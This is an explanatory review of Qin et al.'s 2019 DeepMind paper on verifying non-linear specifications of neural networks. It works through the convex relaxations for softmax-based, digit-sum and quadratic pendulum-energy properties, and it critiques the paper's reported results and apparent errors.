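# Verifying non-linear specifications of neural networks (Qin et al., DeepMind, 2019)

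## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and which properties did earlier methods leave out?

A neural network is a function with many parameters, which a computer adjusts until the function reproduces a set of training examples. Verifying a network means proving that it meets a stated condition, called a specification, for every input in a given set. Up to 2018, most researchers in the field tried to prove that tiny changes to a picture would not change the label an image classifier gives it. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin et al., 2019) covers non-linear conditions, including that a simulated pendulum never gains energy, that a classifier's mistakes stay close in meaning to the right answer, and that misreading digits causes only a small error in their sum.

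### Tests, failed attacks and proofs

Let x be the network's input and y = f(x) its output, each a list of numbers. A specification consists of a function F and a set S of inputs, and the network satisfies it when

F(x, y) ≤ 0 for every x in S, where y = f(x).

Any requirement that one quantity stay at or below another fits this form, since F can be the difference between the two. Ideally, S would contain every reasonable input, but nobody knows how to define the set of all reasonable pictures of a handwritten digit. Qin and colleagues instead take one example from the test data and let S be every input whose coordinates each differ from that example's by at most δ, the perturbation radius. A proof then covers infinitely many inputs, but only those close to that example.

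The usual way to assess a network is to run it on examples held back from training and count the errors. This measures average behaviour, and a network that does very well on average can still fail on an input almost identical to one it handles correctly. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, describe a classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a sloth with over 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel, the classifier labels it a race car, again with over 99% confidence. There are too many nearby pictures to test them all. A digit from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and if each can change by up to two grey levels either way, there are up to 5⁷⁸⁴ variants, or about 10⁵⁴⁸.

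Falsification is a more targeted test, a search for an input that breaks the specification. The search starts at some x in S, finds the small change to x that would raise F fastest, takes a step in that direction, moves the point back into S if it has left, and repeats. If F ever rises above zero, the search has found a counterexample and the specification does not hold. If F never rises above zero, the specification may still fail, because F(x, f(x)) has many separate peaks and the search can get stuck on a low one while a higher one exists elsewhere in S. Failed searches have misled people in practice. Kohli and colleagues report that many image classifiers that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones.

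A verifier computes an upper bound on the same maximum, a number that F cannot exceed anywhere in S. If that number is below zero, the specification holds, and no future attack can find a violation in S. A verifier is sound if it never proves a false specification. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a genuine counterexample. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true specification because its upper bound is too high, in which case it returns "unknown".

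Qin and colleagues chose a sound but incomplete method to limit computation. Deciding exactly whether a specification holds is NP-hard even in the simplest case, so in practice the time needed for the worst instances grows extremely fast with the size of the network. They estimated that in 2019 complete methods could handle networks with a few thousand parameters, and incomplete methods could handle several hundred thousand. Those figures are now out of date. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The two kinds of method are also less distinct now, since complete verifiers often run a fast incomplete method inside their search, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes.

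Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that solvers across the field often treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, while the computer that runs it rounds at every step. Even a sound solver's proof is then about an idealised network, and a property that holds by a very small margin could in principle fail in the real one.

### Why robustness is a linear property

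An image classifier with ten labels outputs ten raw scores, the logits, and its answer is the label with the highest score. For a picture of a cat to stay a cat under every small perturbation, the cat logit has to beat the dog logit, the truck logit and the seven others throughout S. Each of these is a specification of its own. The one for "dog" is

F(x, y) = y(dog) − y(cat) ≤ 0,

which is a weighted sum of the outputs, with weight 1 on dog, −1 on cat and 0 on everything else. A linear specification is any condition of this type, a weighted sum of the outputs plus a constant. "Linear" describes only the last step, from the outputs to the verdict. The network in between is highly non-linear, and that is where the difficulty of ordinary robustness lies.

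Most classifiers also convert their logits into probabilities, using a formula called the softmax:

P(j|x) = exp(yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ).

Here P(j|x) is the probability the classifier gives to label j for input x, and the sum runs over all the labels. The softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the label with the highest logit also has the highest probability. A verifier can therefore ignore the softmax and use the linear condition when the specification concerns only which label ranks first, but not when it depends on how probability is distributed across the labels.

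### Three properties that are not linear

Robustness treats all mistakes alike. Qin and colleagues object that a vision system in a self-driving car may be forgiven for taking a dog for a cat, but not for taking a tree for another car. Their first specification puts a distance d(i, j) between the true label i and every other label j, with d(i, i) = 0, and limits the expected distance:

Σⱼ d(i, j) P(j|x) ≤ ε.

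For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with ten labels, Qin et al. took the distances between labels from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Cat to dog is 0.13, cat to truck 0.28, and automobile to truck 0.00. Some of the distances are odd (a bird is nearer to a frog, at 0.08, than a cat is to a dog), but they separate the animals from the vehicles. No two animals are more than 0.22 apart, nor are any two vehicles, while every animal is at least 0.26 from every vehicle. The limit ε = 0.23 lies between these two values, so a classifier that puts all its probability on one wrong label passes if that label is in the same group as the correct label and fails otherwise.

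The limit is looser than it sounds when a classifier splits its probability between labels. Given a picture of a cat, a classifier could put 80% on "truck" and 20% on "cat" and still pass, since 0.8 × 0.28 is 0.224. The specification rules out gross confusion but allows many less extreme errors, so it is no substitute for robustness.

The softmax makes the condition non-linear. Verifiers in 2018 could already handle non-linear activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies inside its layers. The most common, the ReLU, replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. It acts on one neuron at a time, so a verifier can bound each neuron separately. The softmax is harder to handle because each probability depends on all the logits. Suppose there are three labels, with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24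 and 0.09, and the expected distance from "cat" is 0.057. If the truck logit rises to 2 and the others stay the same, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.42 and the expected distance rises to 0.138. A bound on a single output cannot capture this interaction across neurons, which Qin and colleagues give as the reason earlier algorithms could not handle such properties.

The pendulum brings in a different non-linearity. Engineers sometimes train a network to stand in for a physical simulation: it takes the state of a system and predicts the state a moment later. Here the state is the pendulum's horizontal position w, its height h and its angular velocity ω. With mass m, length l and gravitational acceleration g, the energy is

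E(w, h, ω) = mgh + ½ml²ω²,

and the specification compares the predicted next state, which carries primes, with the current one:

E(w′, h′, ω′) ≤ E(w, h, ω).

A pendulum half a metre long with a 1 kg weight passes its lowest point at 4 radians per second. Its energy is 2.00 joules, with height measured from that point. If the network predicts that a tenth of a second later the weight has risen 4 cm and slowed to 3.5 radians per second, the new energy is 1.92 joules, and the prediction passes because the energy has not increased. If it predicts 3.7 radians per second at the same height, the energy is 2.10 joules and the prediction fails. This condition is quadratic because it squares the velocities. It also depends on the network's input, which the usual linear form leaves out.

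Qin and colleagues call this property conservation of energy. The name is slightly misleading because their pendulum loses energy to friction, and the specification requires only that the predicted energy not exceed the current energy. A network that predicted a dead stop at the bottom of every swing would satisfy it. The specification rules out physically impossible gains in energy, but a network can meet it and still be wrong about nearly everything else.

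The remaining specification concerns what happens to a network's answers further down the line. Imagine an accounting system that reads handwritten amounts and adds them up. Its owner cares about the total, and a misread digit matters only as far as it shifts the total. For N pictures x₁, …, x_N with true digits i₁, …, i_N, the specification limits the expected absolute error in the sum:

Σ |(j₁ − i₁) + … + (j_N − i_N)| × P(j₁|x₁) × … × P(j_N|x_N) ≤ ε,

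where the outer sum runs over every possible combination of readings j₁, …, j_N. Say the true digits are 3 and 5. The classifier gives the first picture a 90% chance of being a 3 and 10% of being an 8, and the second an 80% chance of being a 5 and 20% of being a 6. The four combinations are off by 0, 1, 5 and 6, with probabilities 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02, so the expected error is 0.70. That would pass with ε = 1, the limit Qin and colleagues used for two digits. Errors can also cancel: reading the 3 as a 4 and the 5 as a 4 leaves the total correct. The softmax appears here again, and this time the formula multiplies probabilities from separate runs of the network. The number of combinations grows quickly too, from 100 for two digits to 10,000 for four.

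An appendix adds a fourth property, which keeps the network from becoming completely certain of any label. It requires the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, to stay above a set level. Proof is possible for all four properties because an efficient procedure can enclose their possible values in a convex set.

### How new was it?

The paper appeared in February 2019 as part of a wider effort. A month later, four of its nine authors published a DeepMind blog post on the subject. In it, Kohli and colleagues define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification and set out three lines of work: searching for violations, training networks to avoid them, and proving that none exist. They cite Qin's work as an example of verification that goes beyond adversarial robustness. Kohli explained the motive a few months later in an interview,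 *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). Kohli argued that training examples only partly specify what people want from a machine, so some further check has to establish whether the machine learned the rest. In a later talk, Qin used the phrase "specification-driven machine learning" for the same goal, and included obeying the laws of physics among the examples.

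Qin and colleagues say that earlier work had focused on linear functions of the output. This is true of a paper that four of them had written the year before, *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018). In the abstract, Dvijotham and colleagues describe a framework for "a general class of activation functions and specifications", but they assume that a finite set of linear constraints describes the permitted outputs, so the framework does not cover the pendulum. It is general in the activation functions and inputs it allows. For instance, they can handle an attacker who may alter only a limited number of pixels, or check whether a network's output always rises when its inputs rise. In both cases, the quantity they check is still a weighted sum of outputs.

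Only the sum-of-digits property overlaps with earlier work. Dvijotham and colleagues had already bounded how far an attacker could push the sum of two MNIST digits from its true value by splitting a fixed amount of perturbation between the two images. They added up the predicted labels, which are the digits with the highest logits, so the property could be checked with linear comparisons between logits. The 2019 paper introduced a non-linear form of the property that weights every possible digit by its probability. If a classifier gives a handwritten 3 a 51% chance of being a 3 and a 49% chance of being an 8, the predicted label is right and its error is zero, but the expected error is 2.45.

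*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018), which came from outside DeepMind, is harder to reconcile with the claim, and Qin and colleagues do not cite it. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska compute upper and lower bounds on any Lipschitz continuous function of a network's outputs, meaning one whose value cannot change faster than some fixed rate. The softmax is such a function, and they bounded softmax probabilities. In one test they let eight pixels of a handwritten 0 take any value and showed that the classifier's confidence in "0" could not fall below 74.36%. The expected semantic distance would also have fitted their framework.

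So a method for some non-linear properties already existed in principle. But Ruan and colleagues used it only for output ranges, safety and robustness, and the computation it needs depends on how many inputs are free to vary. They compared it with other tools on small networks with two or five inputs, and their image experiments varied eight inputs at a time. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 inputs, all of which vary at once under the specifications of Qin and colleagues. The function in Ruan and colleagues' method also takes only the network's outputs, so the pendulum condition, which compares output with input, would need a workaround such as a network that copies its input to its output. The abstract of the 2019 paper therefore slightly overstates the gap, though the paper's later statement that "most prior work" had assumed linear specifications is accurate.

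## How does the method prove a non-linear property?

A search for the highest value of F can get stuck at a lower peak because the network's ReLUs and F itself are non-linear. Qin and colleagues avoid this with a convex relaxation, which replaces each non-linear part with a larger, convex set that contains it. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A weighted sum has no lower peaks on a convex set, so a solver can find its maximum there. Because the sets are larger, this maximum may be higher than the real maximum of F.

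### Bounding and relaxing the network

The method first finds a lower and an upper limit for every number the network computes. S sets the limits on the inputs. If a neuron computes 2p − 3q + 1, with p between 0 and 1 and q between −1 and 1, the result lies between −2 and 6 before the ReLU and between 0 and 6 after it. Bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer until it reaches the outputs.

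Simple interval arithmetic ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Each neuron can reach 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 for their sum. But only one can be positive at a time, so their sum never exceeds 1.

The second step recovers some of this lost information. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, described each ReLU by three inequalities. If c is the number going in, with limits L < 0 < U, and d is the number coming out, then

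d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, and d ≤ U(c − L)/(U − L).

On a graph of d against c, these lines enclose a triangle, and two of its sides are the ReLU. If c cannot change sign, the ReLU is a straight line on that range and needs no relaxation. In the two-neuron example, the upper sides of the triangles are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1 for every x, so the relaxation gives the exact answer, 1, whereas interval arithmetic gave 2.

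All these conditions are linear, so maximising a weighted sum of the variables under them is a linear program, a standard problem that solvers handle quickly. Ehlers also used linear programs to improve the limits, by minimising and maximising each neuron's value in turn. Narrower limits give thinner triangles, which can narrow the limits further. Qin and colleagues leave the choice of bounding technique open.

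The triangles can still be too loose. Take two inputs p and q between −1 and 1, and the neurons ReLU(p + q) and ReLU(p − q). Their sum never exceeds 2. But at p = 1 and q = 0, where both neurons equal 1, each triangle allows values up to 1.5, so their sum can reach 3. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that, in general, relaxing each neuron separately ignores the dependencies between neurons in the same layer. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that even the best possible layer-by-layer relaxation gave loose bounds on the ordinary robustness problems it tested. Qin and colleagues use the same triangles, so their method has this weakness even before it accounts for F.

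### From a relaxation to a proof

The third step deals with F. Let T be the set of all triples (x, y, z) in which x lies in S, y lies in the range set by the output limits, and z = F(x, y). Qin and colleagues call a specification convex-relaxable if an efficient procedure can produce a convex set C that contains T. They also require S, the output range and C to be compact, which here means that each is bounded and includes its edges.

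The definition requires C to contain T, but not to fit it closely. If F stays between −1,000 and 1,000 on the permitted ranges, a box that allows every z between those two numbers qualifies as C, although it is too loose to prove anything. Nearly any continuous function whose range someone can bound is therefore formally convex-relaxable. Proving properties in practice requires finding a tight C for each kind of property.

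The last step puts the pieces together. Write x₀ for the input, x_K for the output, and Wₖ and bₖ for the weights and constants of layer k. The solver's problem is then to

maximise z

subject to (x₀, x_K, z) in C,

xₖ₊₁ in Relax(Wₖxₖ + bₖ) for every layer k,

Lₖ ≤ xₖ ≤ Uₖ for every layer k,

where Relax stands for the triangles. Lemma 3.1 of the paper states that this is a convex problem and that, if its maximum is below zero, F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in S.

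For any input x in S, the network's values at each layer satisfy every constraint, because each triangle contains its ReLU and the limits are valid. The triple (x, f(x), F(x, f(x))) therefore belongs to T and so to C. The solver maximises over C, so F(x, f(x)) cannot exceed the maximum. If the maximum is negative, F is negative for every input in S.

The maximum can be positive even when the property is true, because the solver also searches over candidates that no real input produces, such as the pair of neurons at 1.5 above. A user can run the actual network on the input part of the solver's answer. If F is positive there, that input is a counterexample; otherwise, the check is inconclusive.

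Current tools rarely give the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that modern verifiers enclose each activation function between two lines, one above and one below. The verifiers then substitute these lines through the network from output to input. Under mild conditions, this gives the same bound as a linear program built from the same lines, in much less time.

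### Properties that use the softmax

With dⱼ for the distance from the true label to label j, the semantic specification is

Σⱼ dⱼ exp(yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ) ≤ ε.

The denominator is always positive, so Qin and colleagues multiply both sides by it and collect the terms:

F(x, y) = Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)(dⱼ − ε) ≤ 0.

Each term now depends on a single logit, which removes the interaction that made the softmax hard to handle. A label's weight is positive if it is farther than ε from the true label and negative if it is nearer. The new F is not in units of distance, so only its sign has a direct meaning.

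The exponentials remain. Qin and colleagues introduce a variable tⱼ to stand for exp(yⱼ). Because the exponential curves upwards, it lies below the chord joining its two end points on the range from L to U, and above all of its tangents:

tⱼ ≤ exp(L) + (exp(U) − exp(L))(yⱼ − L)/(U − L),

tⱼ ≥ exp(η)(yⱼ − η + 1) for every η between L and U.

When the solver maximises F, it raises tⱼ to the chord if its weight is positive and lowers it to the tangents if its weight is negative. With these linear bounds, the whole problem is a linear program. The program can include only finitely many tangents. Leaving some out makes the bound looser, but it remains sound.

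The formulas use the range of each raw logit, which can make the bounds looser than necessary. Adding the same number to every logit changes every exponential but leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead use differences between logits, which may have narrower ranges. They also bound each probability directly, including the division that Qin and colleagues avoid. This is necessary when a softmax is in the middle of a network, where there is no fixed limit ε to multiply through.

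### An example with three logits

A small example, not taken from the paper, shows how the width of the range decides the outcome. Suppose a network turns a single input x into the logits 0, x and 2x. The first label is correct, the distances are 0, 0.5 and 0.05, and ε = 0.2. Then

F = −0.2 + 0.3eˣ − 0.15e²ˣ.

This is a downward parabola in eˣ that peaks at eˣ = 1, or x = 0. F is −0.05 there, so the property holds for every x.

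Let x range from −1 to 1. The weight on eˣ is positive, so the solver uses its chord, 1.543 + 1.175x. The weight on e²ˣ is negative, so the solver uses its tangents, which come as close to the curve as anyone likes if there are enough of them. The relaxed problem is to maximise

−0.2 + 0.3(1.543 + 1.175x) − 0.15e²ˣ.

The maximum is about +0.115, at x ≈ 0.08, so the method does not prove the property. There, the stand-in for eˣ is 1.64, while the true value is 1.08. With only three tangents, touching the curve where the third logit is −2, 0 and 2, the maximum would be about +0.147.

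If x ranges from −0.3 to 0.3 instead, the chord is 1.045 + 1.015x and the maximum is about −0.036, which proves the property and keeps most of the true margin. Halfway along the range, the gap between chord and curve shrinks from 0.54 to 0.05, because the gap is roughly proportional to the square of the range's width. The property is therefore easier to prove for small perturbation radii, and splitting a wide range into pieces can also help.

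| Range of x | Bound from separate limits on each logit | Bound from the relaxation | True maximum of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | +0.595 | +0.115 | −0.05 |
| −0.3 to 0.3 | +0.123 | −0.036 | −0.05 |

The second column shows the result without the network's constraints. That calculation combines the highest possible eˣ with the lowest possible e²ˣ, although no single x gives both, and it fails to prove the property on either range.

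### Products of probabilities

The digit-sum specification multiplies probabilities from separate pictures. Qin and colleagues say only that "a similar procedure" covers it and that the constraints they used were linear. The most direct version multiplies through by both denominators. For two pictures with logits y and y′ and true digits i₁ and i₂, the condition becomes

Σ exp(y(j₁) + y′(j₂)) × (|j₁ + j₂ − i₁ − i₂| − ε) ≤ 0,

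where the sum runs over all 100 pairs of readings j₁ and j₂. A product of two exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so chords and tangents work as before.

But the range of a sum of two logits is as wide as their two ranges combined. If each logit lies between −0.3 and 0.3, the chord for one exponential is at most about 0.05 too high. For the sum, which runs from −0.6 to 0.6, the error reaches about 0.19, and each additional digit widens the range further. Qin and colleagues suspect that these products are the reason their bound on this property is loose. As a possible remedy, they suggest signomial relaxations, which treat a weighted sum of such exponentials as a whole.

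### Quadratic properties

The pendulum's energy contains squares of both inputs and outputs. Qin and colleagues give a relaxation for any quadratic specification. They put the number 1, the inputs and the outputs into one list, α = (1, x, y), so that F becomes a weighted sum of products:

F = Σ Qᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ, with fixed weights Qᵢⱼ.

The 1 lets a linear term, such as a multiple of the height, be written as a product too. Optimising a general quadratic function over a box is NP-hard (Qiu and Yıldırım, 2023, *On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs*). The standard way round this is to replace each product with its own variable Xᵢⱼ. F is then Σ Qᵢⱼ Xᵢⱼ, which is linear, and the hard part is the constraint X = ααᵀ, where ααᵀ is the table of all products of entries of α.

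Three kinds of constraint replace that requirement. For a product of two different variables, the starting point is that (αᵢ − Lᵢ)(αⱼ − Lⱼ) cannot be negative, since neither bracket can. Multiplying out gives the first of the four McCormick inequalities, and the other pairings of limits give the rest:

Xᵢⱼ ≥ Lᵢαⱼ + Lⱼαᵢ − LᵢLⱼ

Xᵢⱼ ≥ Uᵢαⱼ + Uⱼαᵢ − UᵢUⱼ

Xᵢⱼ ≤ Uᵢαⱼ + Lⱼαᵢ − UᵢLⱼ

Xᵢⱼ ≤ Lᵢαⱼ + Uⱼαᵢ − LᵢUⱼ

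Some subscripts in the appendix to the 2019 paper are wrong. Mitchell, Pang and Yu (2011), in *Convex Quadratic Relaxations of Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programs*, give the inequalities correctly and add that no convex relaxation of a single product is tighter if only the ranges of its two factors are known.

The diagonal entries of X represent the squares of the αᵢ. Much like the exponentials, each entry is bounded below by the curve αᵢ² and above by a chord: αᵢ² ≤ Xᵢᵢ ≤ (Lᵢ + Uᵢ)αᵢ − LᵢUᵢ.

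The remaining constraint relates the products to one another by requiring X − ααᵀ to be positive semidefinite, which means that vᵀ(X − ααᵀ)v ≥ 0 for every list of numbers v. The true X satisfies this because it equals ααᵀ. Watanabe, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Forest Characterization of When SDP-RLT Strengthens RLT for Bilinear Terms*, show that this constraint is equivalent to a condition on a larger matrix whose entries are 1, α and X. That condition is convex, and a problem that includes it is a semidefinite program.

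The semidefinite constraint can tighten the bound, as maximising −(p − q)² for p and q between −1 and 1 shows. This expression equals −p² + 2pq − q² and is never positive. At p = q = 0, however, the separate inequalities allow the stand-ins for p² and q² to be 0 while the stand-in for pq is 1, which gives a total of 2. The semidefinite constraint rules out that combination, because v = (1, −1) on p and q gives −2, and it lowers the maximum to 0. The drawback is the size of X, which would have about 9.5 million entries for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs.

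For the pendulum, α = (1, w, h, ω, w′, h′, ω′) and X has only 49 entries. With a length of half a metre and a mass of 1 kg, the specification is

F = 9.81(h′ − h) + 0.125(ω′² − ω²) ≤ 0.

The non-zero weights in Q are 0.125 for ω′ with itself, −0.125 for ω with itself, and ±4.905 for each of the two cells that pair 1 with h′ or h. The solver raises the stand-in for ω′² to its chord and lowers the one for ω² to the true square. If ω′ lies between L and U, the relaxed quantity is

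z = 9.81(h′ − h) + 0.125((L + U)ω′ − LU − ω²).

The chord overstates ω′² by at most (U − L)²/4. A range 0.2 radians per second wide adds at most 0.00125 joules to the bound, far less than the margin of about 0.08 joules in the earlier example of a prediction that passes. A range 2 radians per second wide could add 0.125 joules, which is more than that margin.

The pendulum's energy contains no product of two different variables, so the semidefinite constraint is redundant. The solver can set every Xᵢⱼ with i ≠ j to αᵢαⱼ, whatever values it chooses for the squares. Then X − ααᵀ is a diagonal matrix with no negative entries, so the constraint holds without lowering the maximum. Qin and colleagues still measured a small gain from adding the constraint. The two programs they compared probably differed in some other way, such as how closely they followed the curve of each square.

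The constraint matters more for properties that multiply different variables. Watanabe and colleagues consider such products, without squares, and draw a graph with a point for each variable and a line for each product. They prove that the semidefinite constraint tightens the McCormick relaxation exactly when the graph contains a closed loop, as it does for the products pq, qr and rp. They also construct problems in which the McCormick bound exceeds the semidefinite bound by a factor that grows with the number of variables.

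## How much could the method prove, and what did the proofs say about the models?

If the method proves a property for only a few test examples, the network may violate the property on the others, or the relaxation may be too loose to prove it. Qin and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by running a verifier and a falsifier on the same examples. They then asked whether the network with more proofs was also better.

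### Two limits on an unknown share

For any network, property and perturbation radius, there is some share of test examples for which the property really does hold throughout the surrounding box. Qin and colleagues call this share β, and computing it exactly is usually impractical. The verification bound is the share of examples for which the verifier finds a proof. The adversarial bound is the share for which falsification finds no violation. An example with a proof has no violation to find, and an example with a known violation does not count towards β, so

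verification bound ≤ β ≤ adversarial bound.

Suppose the verifier proves the specification for 900 of 1,000 examples and the search finds counterexamples for 60. The other 40 are undecided, so β lies between 90% and 94%. The verifier can have missed at most 4 percentage points, and possibly less, since a better search might find counterexamples for some of the 40. Qin and colleagues used 20 random restarts to make their search less likely to get stuck.

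A small gap is impressive only if a large one was possible. If a verifier proves 99% of examples, the gap cannot exceed one percentage point, however loose the relaxation. The gap must also be small when the search finds violations for nearly every example.

Incomplete methods often can't verify networks trained in the usual way, even when attacks also fail. For the image experiments, Qin and colleagues therefore used an existing training method that rewards a network for being provably robust. The gaps would probably have been larger on ordinary classifiers.

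The CIFAR-10 network had four convolutional and three linear layers, with 860,000 parameters. The digit and pendulum networks each had two linear layers, with 15,880 and 120 parameters respectively. Those counts match a single hidden layer of 20 neurons without constant terms (784 × 20 + 20 × 10 for the digits and 3 × 20 + 20 × 3 for the pendulum).

The gaps in the table are in percentage points. The radii are 2/255 and 6/255 of the pixel range for images, and 0.02 and 0.06 for the pendulum. The pendulum results use a grid search instead of the adversarial bound.

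| Property | Gap at the smaller radius | Gap at the larger radius |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic distance | under 0.9 | under 0.9 |
| Sum of two digits (main text) | under 1.5 | about 13 |
| Sum of two digits (appendix) | 4.2 | 19.9 |
| Sum of three digits | 14.1 | 49.7 |
| Sum of four digits | 26.1 | 51.8 |
| Minimum entropy | 19.9 | about 44 |
| Pendulum energy | 3.98 | 22.05 |

### Results on images

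The semantic property had the smallest gap even though its network was by far the largest. Solving the linear program took roughly 3 to 10 seconds per image on a desktop with one GPU, so the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take between 8 and 28 hours. That was practical for a one-off check in 2019, and the method left fewer than one image in a hundred undecided.

Digit sums were harder, and the paper gives two sets of figures for them. Both are for two digits and, according to Qin and colleagues, come from the same network. The gaps are clearly larger in the appendix than in the main text, and the paper does not explain why. The safer reading is that the method missed up to 4.2 points at the smaller radius and up to 19.9 at the larger one.

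Results were worse for longer sums, partly because the network did badly even without perturbation, meeting the limit on only 72.6% of two-digit sums and 53.3% of four-digit sums. A sum that fails without perturbation also fails at every radius, so the adversarial bound for four digits should be at most 53.3%. Subtracting the gap of 51.8 points leaves at most 1.5% of four-digit sums with a proof at the larger radius. The gap barely grows between three and four digits because the number of proofs was already almost zero and could hardly fall further.

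The entropy property used a minimum of 0.1 and the same network size. Some of its large gap may come from an algebra error. Let Z be the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Multiplying the condition by Z should produce the term −Z log Z, but the appendix has −log Z. The printed expression exceeds the correct one by (Z − 1) log Z, which is never negative. A proof of the printed condition would therefore also prove the correct one, but it would be harder to find. It is unclear whether the code contained the same error.

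### Results on the pendulum

Qin and colleagues trained the pendulum networks on data from the physics simulator MuJoCo. They generated 90,000 pairs of states a tenth of a second apart and kept 27,000 for testing. The input has only three coordinates, so they could compare their proofs with a brute-force search over a grid of 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02, the grid search found no violation for 73.98% of test states. The convex relaxation proved the property for 70.00% of them and was about ten times faster.

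Qin et al. call the grid search exhaustive verification, but it can miss a violation that lies between two grid points. It is therefore a thorough falsifier, and its result is an upper limit on β. The true value of β at this radius is between 70.00% and 73.98%, which is still a good result for the relaxation.

How thorough the search was depends on where the 239,000 points were, which the description doesn't specify. If they covered the whole range of inputs, from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, there were about 62 along each side, roughly 0.03 apart, so a box 0.04 wide would contain only one or two points per side. If all the points were inside each box, the grid was extremely fine.

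There is also some doubt about which network these figures describe. Qin and colleagues trained two pendulum networks, A and B, and say they measured tightness on A. At a radius of 0.06, they proved the property for 64.16% of test states with A. Adding the gap of 22.05 points would mean the grid found no violations for 86.21% of states, up from 73.98% at a radius of 0.02. But each larger box contains the smaller one, so the share without violations should fall as the radius grows. The figures do fit B, whose verification bound at the larger radius was 34.53%, because adding the gap gives 56.58%. An appendix on the same property also uses B, so the main text probably names the wrong network.

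That appendix also reports that adding the semidefinite constraint raised the share of test states proved to satisfy the property by 0.9 percentage points at radii up to 0.02, and by 4.8 points at larger radii. The constraint should be redundant for this property, so it probably didn't cause these gains itself, and they are only weak evidence that semidefinite programming is worth the extra computation.

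The input boxes also make the property stricter than physics requires. The network receives the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle, and the verifier lets each vary separately. On a rigid rod their squares must add up to 1, but at most points in the box they do not. At a radius of 0.06, the box includes states in which the half-metre rod is up to about 4 cm too long or too short. No real pendulum can be in such a state, and the training data contained none, but a single violation there fails the whole test example.

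The property allows no margin for error. A pendulum almost at rest at its lowest point has almost no energy to lose, so the network violates the specification if it predicts a state with even slightly more energy. Such an error may be too small to matter to anyone using the simulation. Some of the failures are probably errors of this size, and a small tolerance in F would remove them.

### Did more proofs mean a better model?

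Qin and colleagues imagine someone who has to choose between two models that do about equally well on ordinary test data, without knowing how either was trained. They argue that the verification bound can show which model will be better at the task.

The strongest evidence comes from the pendulum. Model B was trained only to minimise prediction error. Model A's training also penalised any difference between the predicted and true energy, with an extra penalty for energy gains. As a result, the verification bound at a radius of 0.06 was almost twice as high for A as for B. Qin and colleagues then ran each network for 200 steps, or 20 simulated seconds, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. The pendulum predicted by Model A stayed much closer to the simulator's trajectory and eventually came to rest hanging straight down, while the one predicted by Model B kept swinging.

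Anyone choosing by the usual test, error on a single step, would have picked the wrong model for this purpose. B's error was 0.054, while A's was 0.072, a third higher. Small errors in energy matter little over one step, but if a network keeps replacing the energy that friction removes, its pendulum never stops.

A's higher verification bound seems to reflect that it obeys the property more often than B, not merely that it is easier to analyse. If the grid figures belong to B, at most 56.58% of B's test states satisfy the property at a radius of 0.06, while the proofs cover 64.16% of A's.

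Finding this out may not have required a proof. Counting how often each network predicts a gain in energy on unmodified test states would take a fraction of a second and might have ranked the two models in the same order, but Qin and colleagues do not report that count. They also compared only one pair of networks, on one plotted trajectory, and A's energy penalty could have caused both its higher bound and its steadier long-run behavior. A stronger test would be to train many networks in different ways and check whether the verification bound predicts long-run error better than measures that take less computation.

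For the semantic property, the verification bounds were 93.5% for model A and 84.3% for model B, at an unstated radius. Both models came from robust training, with a heavier penalty for A. To illustrate the difference in practice, Qin and colleagues blended photographs of an airplane, a ship and a truck in varying proportions and mapped the label each model gave to every blend. Model A's labels were more consistent, while B more often labeled the blends as animals. An appendix has a second map of the same sort. The maps illustrate the difference but hardly test it, because many of the blends are well outside the small boxes that the verifier examined around original photographs, and the paper gives no count of vehicles labeled as animals across the test set.

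There is no comparison at all for digit sums, although Qin and colleagues say that they made one for each specification.

### A classifier that ignores the picture

A classifier can satisfy the semantic property without looking at the picture, a more basic problem that Qin and colleagues do not discuss. One that always gives each of the ten labels a probability of 10% would do so. In their table of distances, the nine distances from "airplane" to the other labels add up to 2.25, so the expected distance is 0.225, which is under the limit of 0.23. Airplane is the worst case, and the expected distances for the other labels range from 0.191 for "bird" to 0.222 for "ship". The table rounds distances to two decimal places, but this can change the result by at most 0.0045, which is too little to break the limit.

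This classifier is right one time in ten, but it satisfies the specification for every image at every radius, so its verification bound is 100%, higher than that of either A or B. A far more useful classifier that confidently labels 95 of 100 images correctly, but confidently mistakes an animal for a vehicle in the other five, cannot have a verification bound above 95%.

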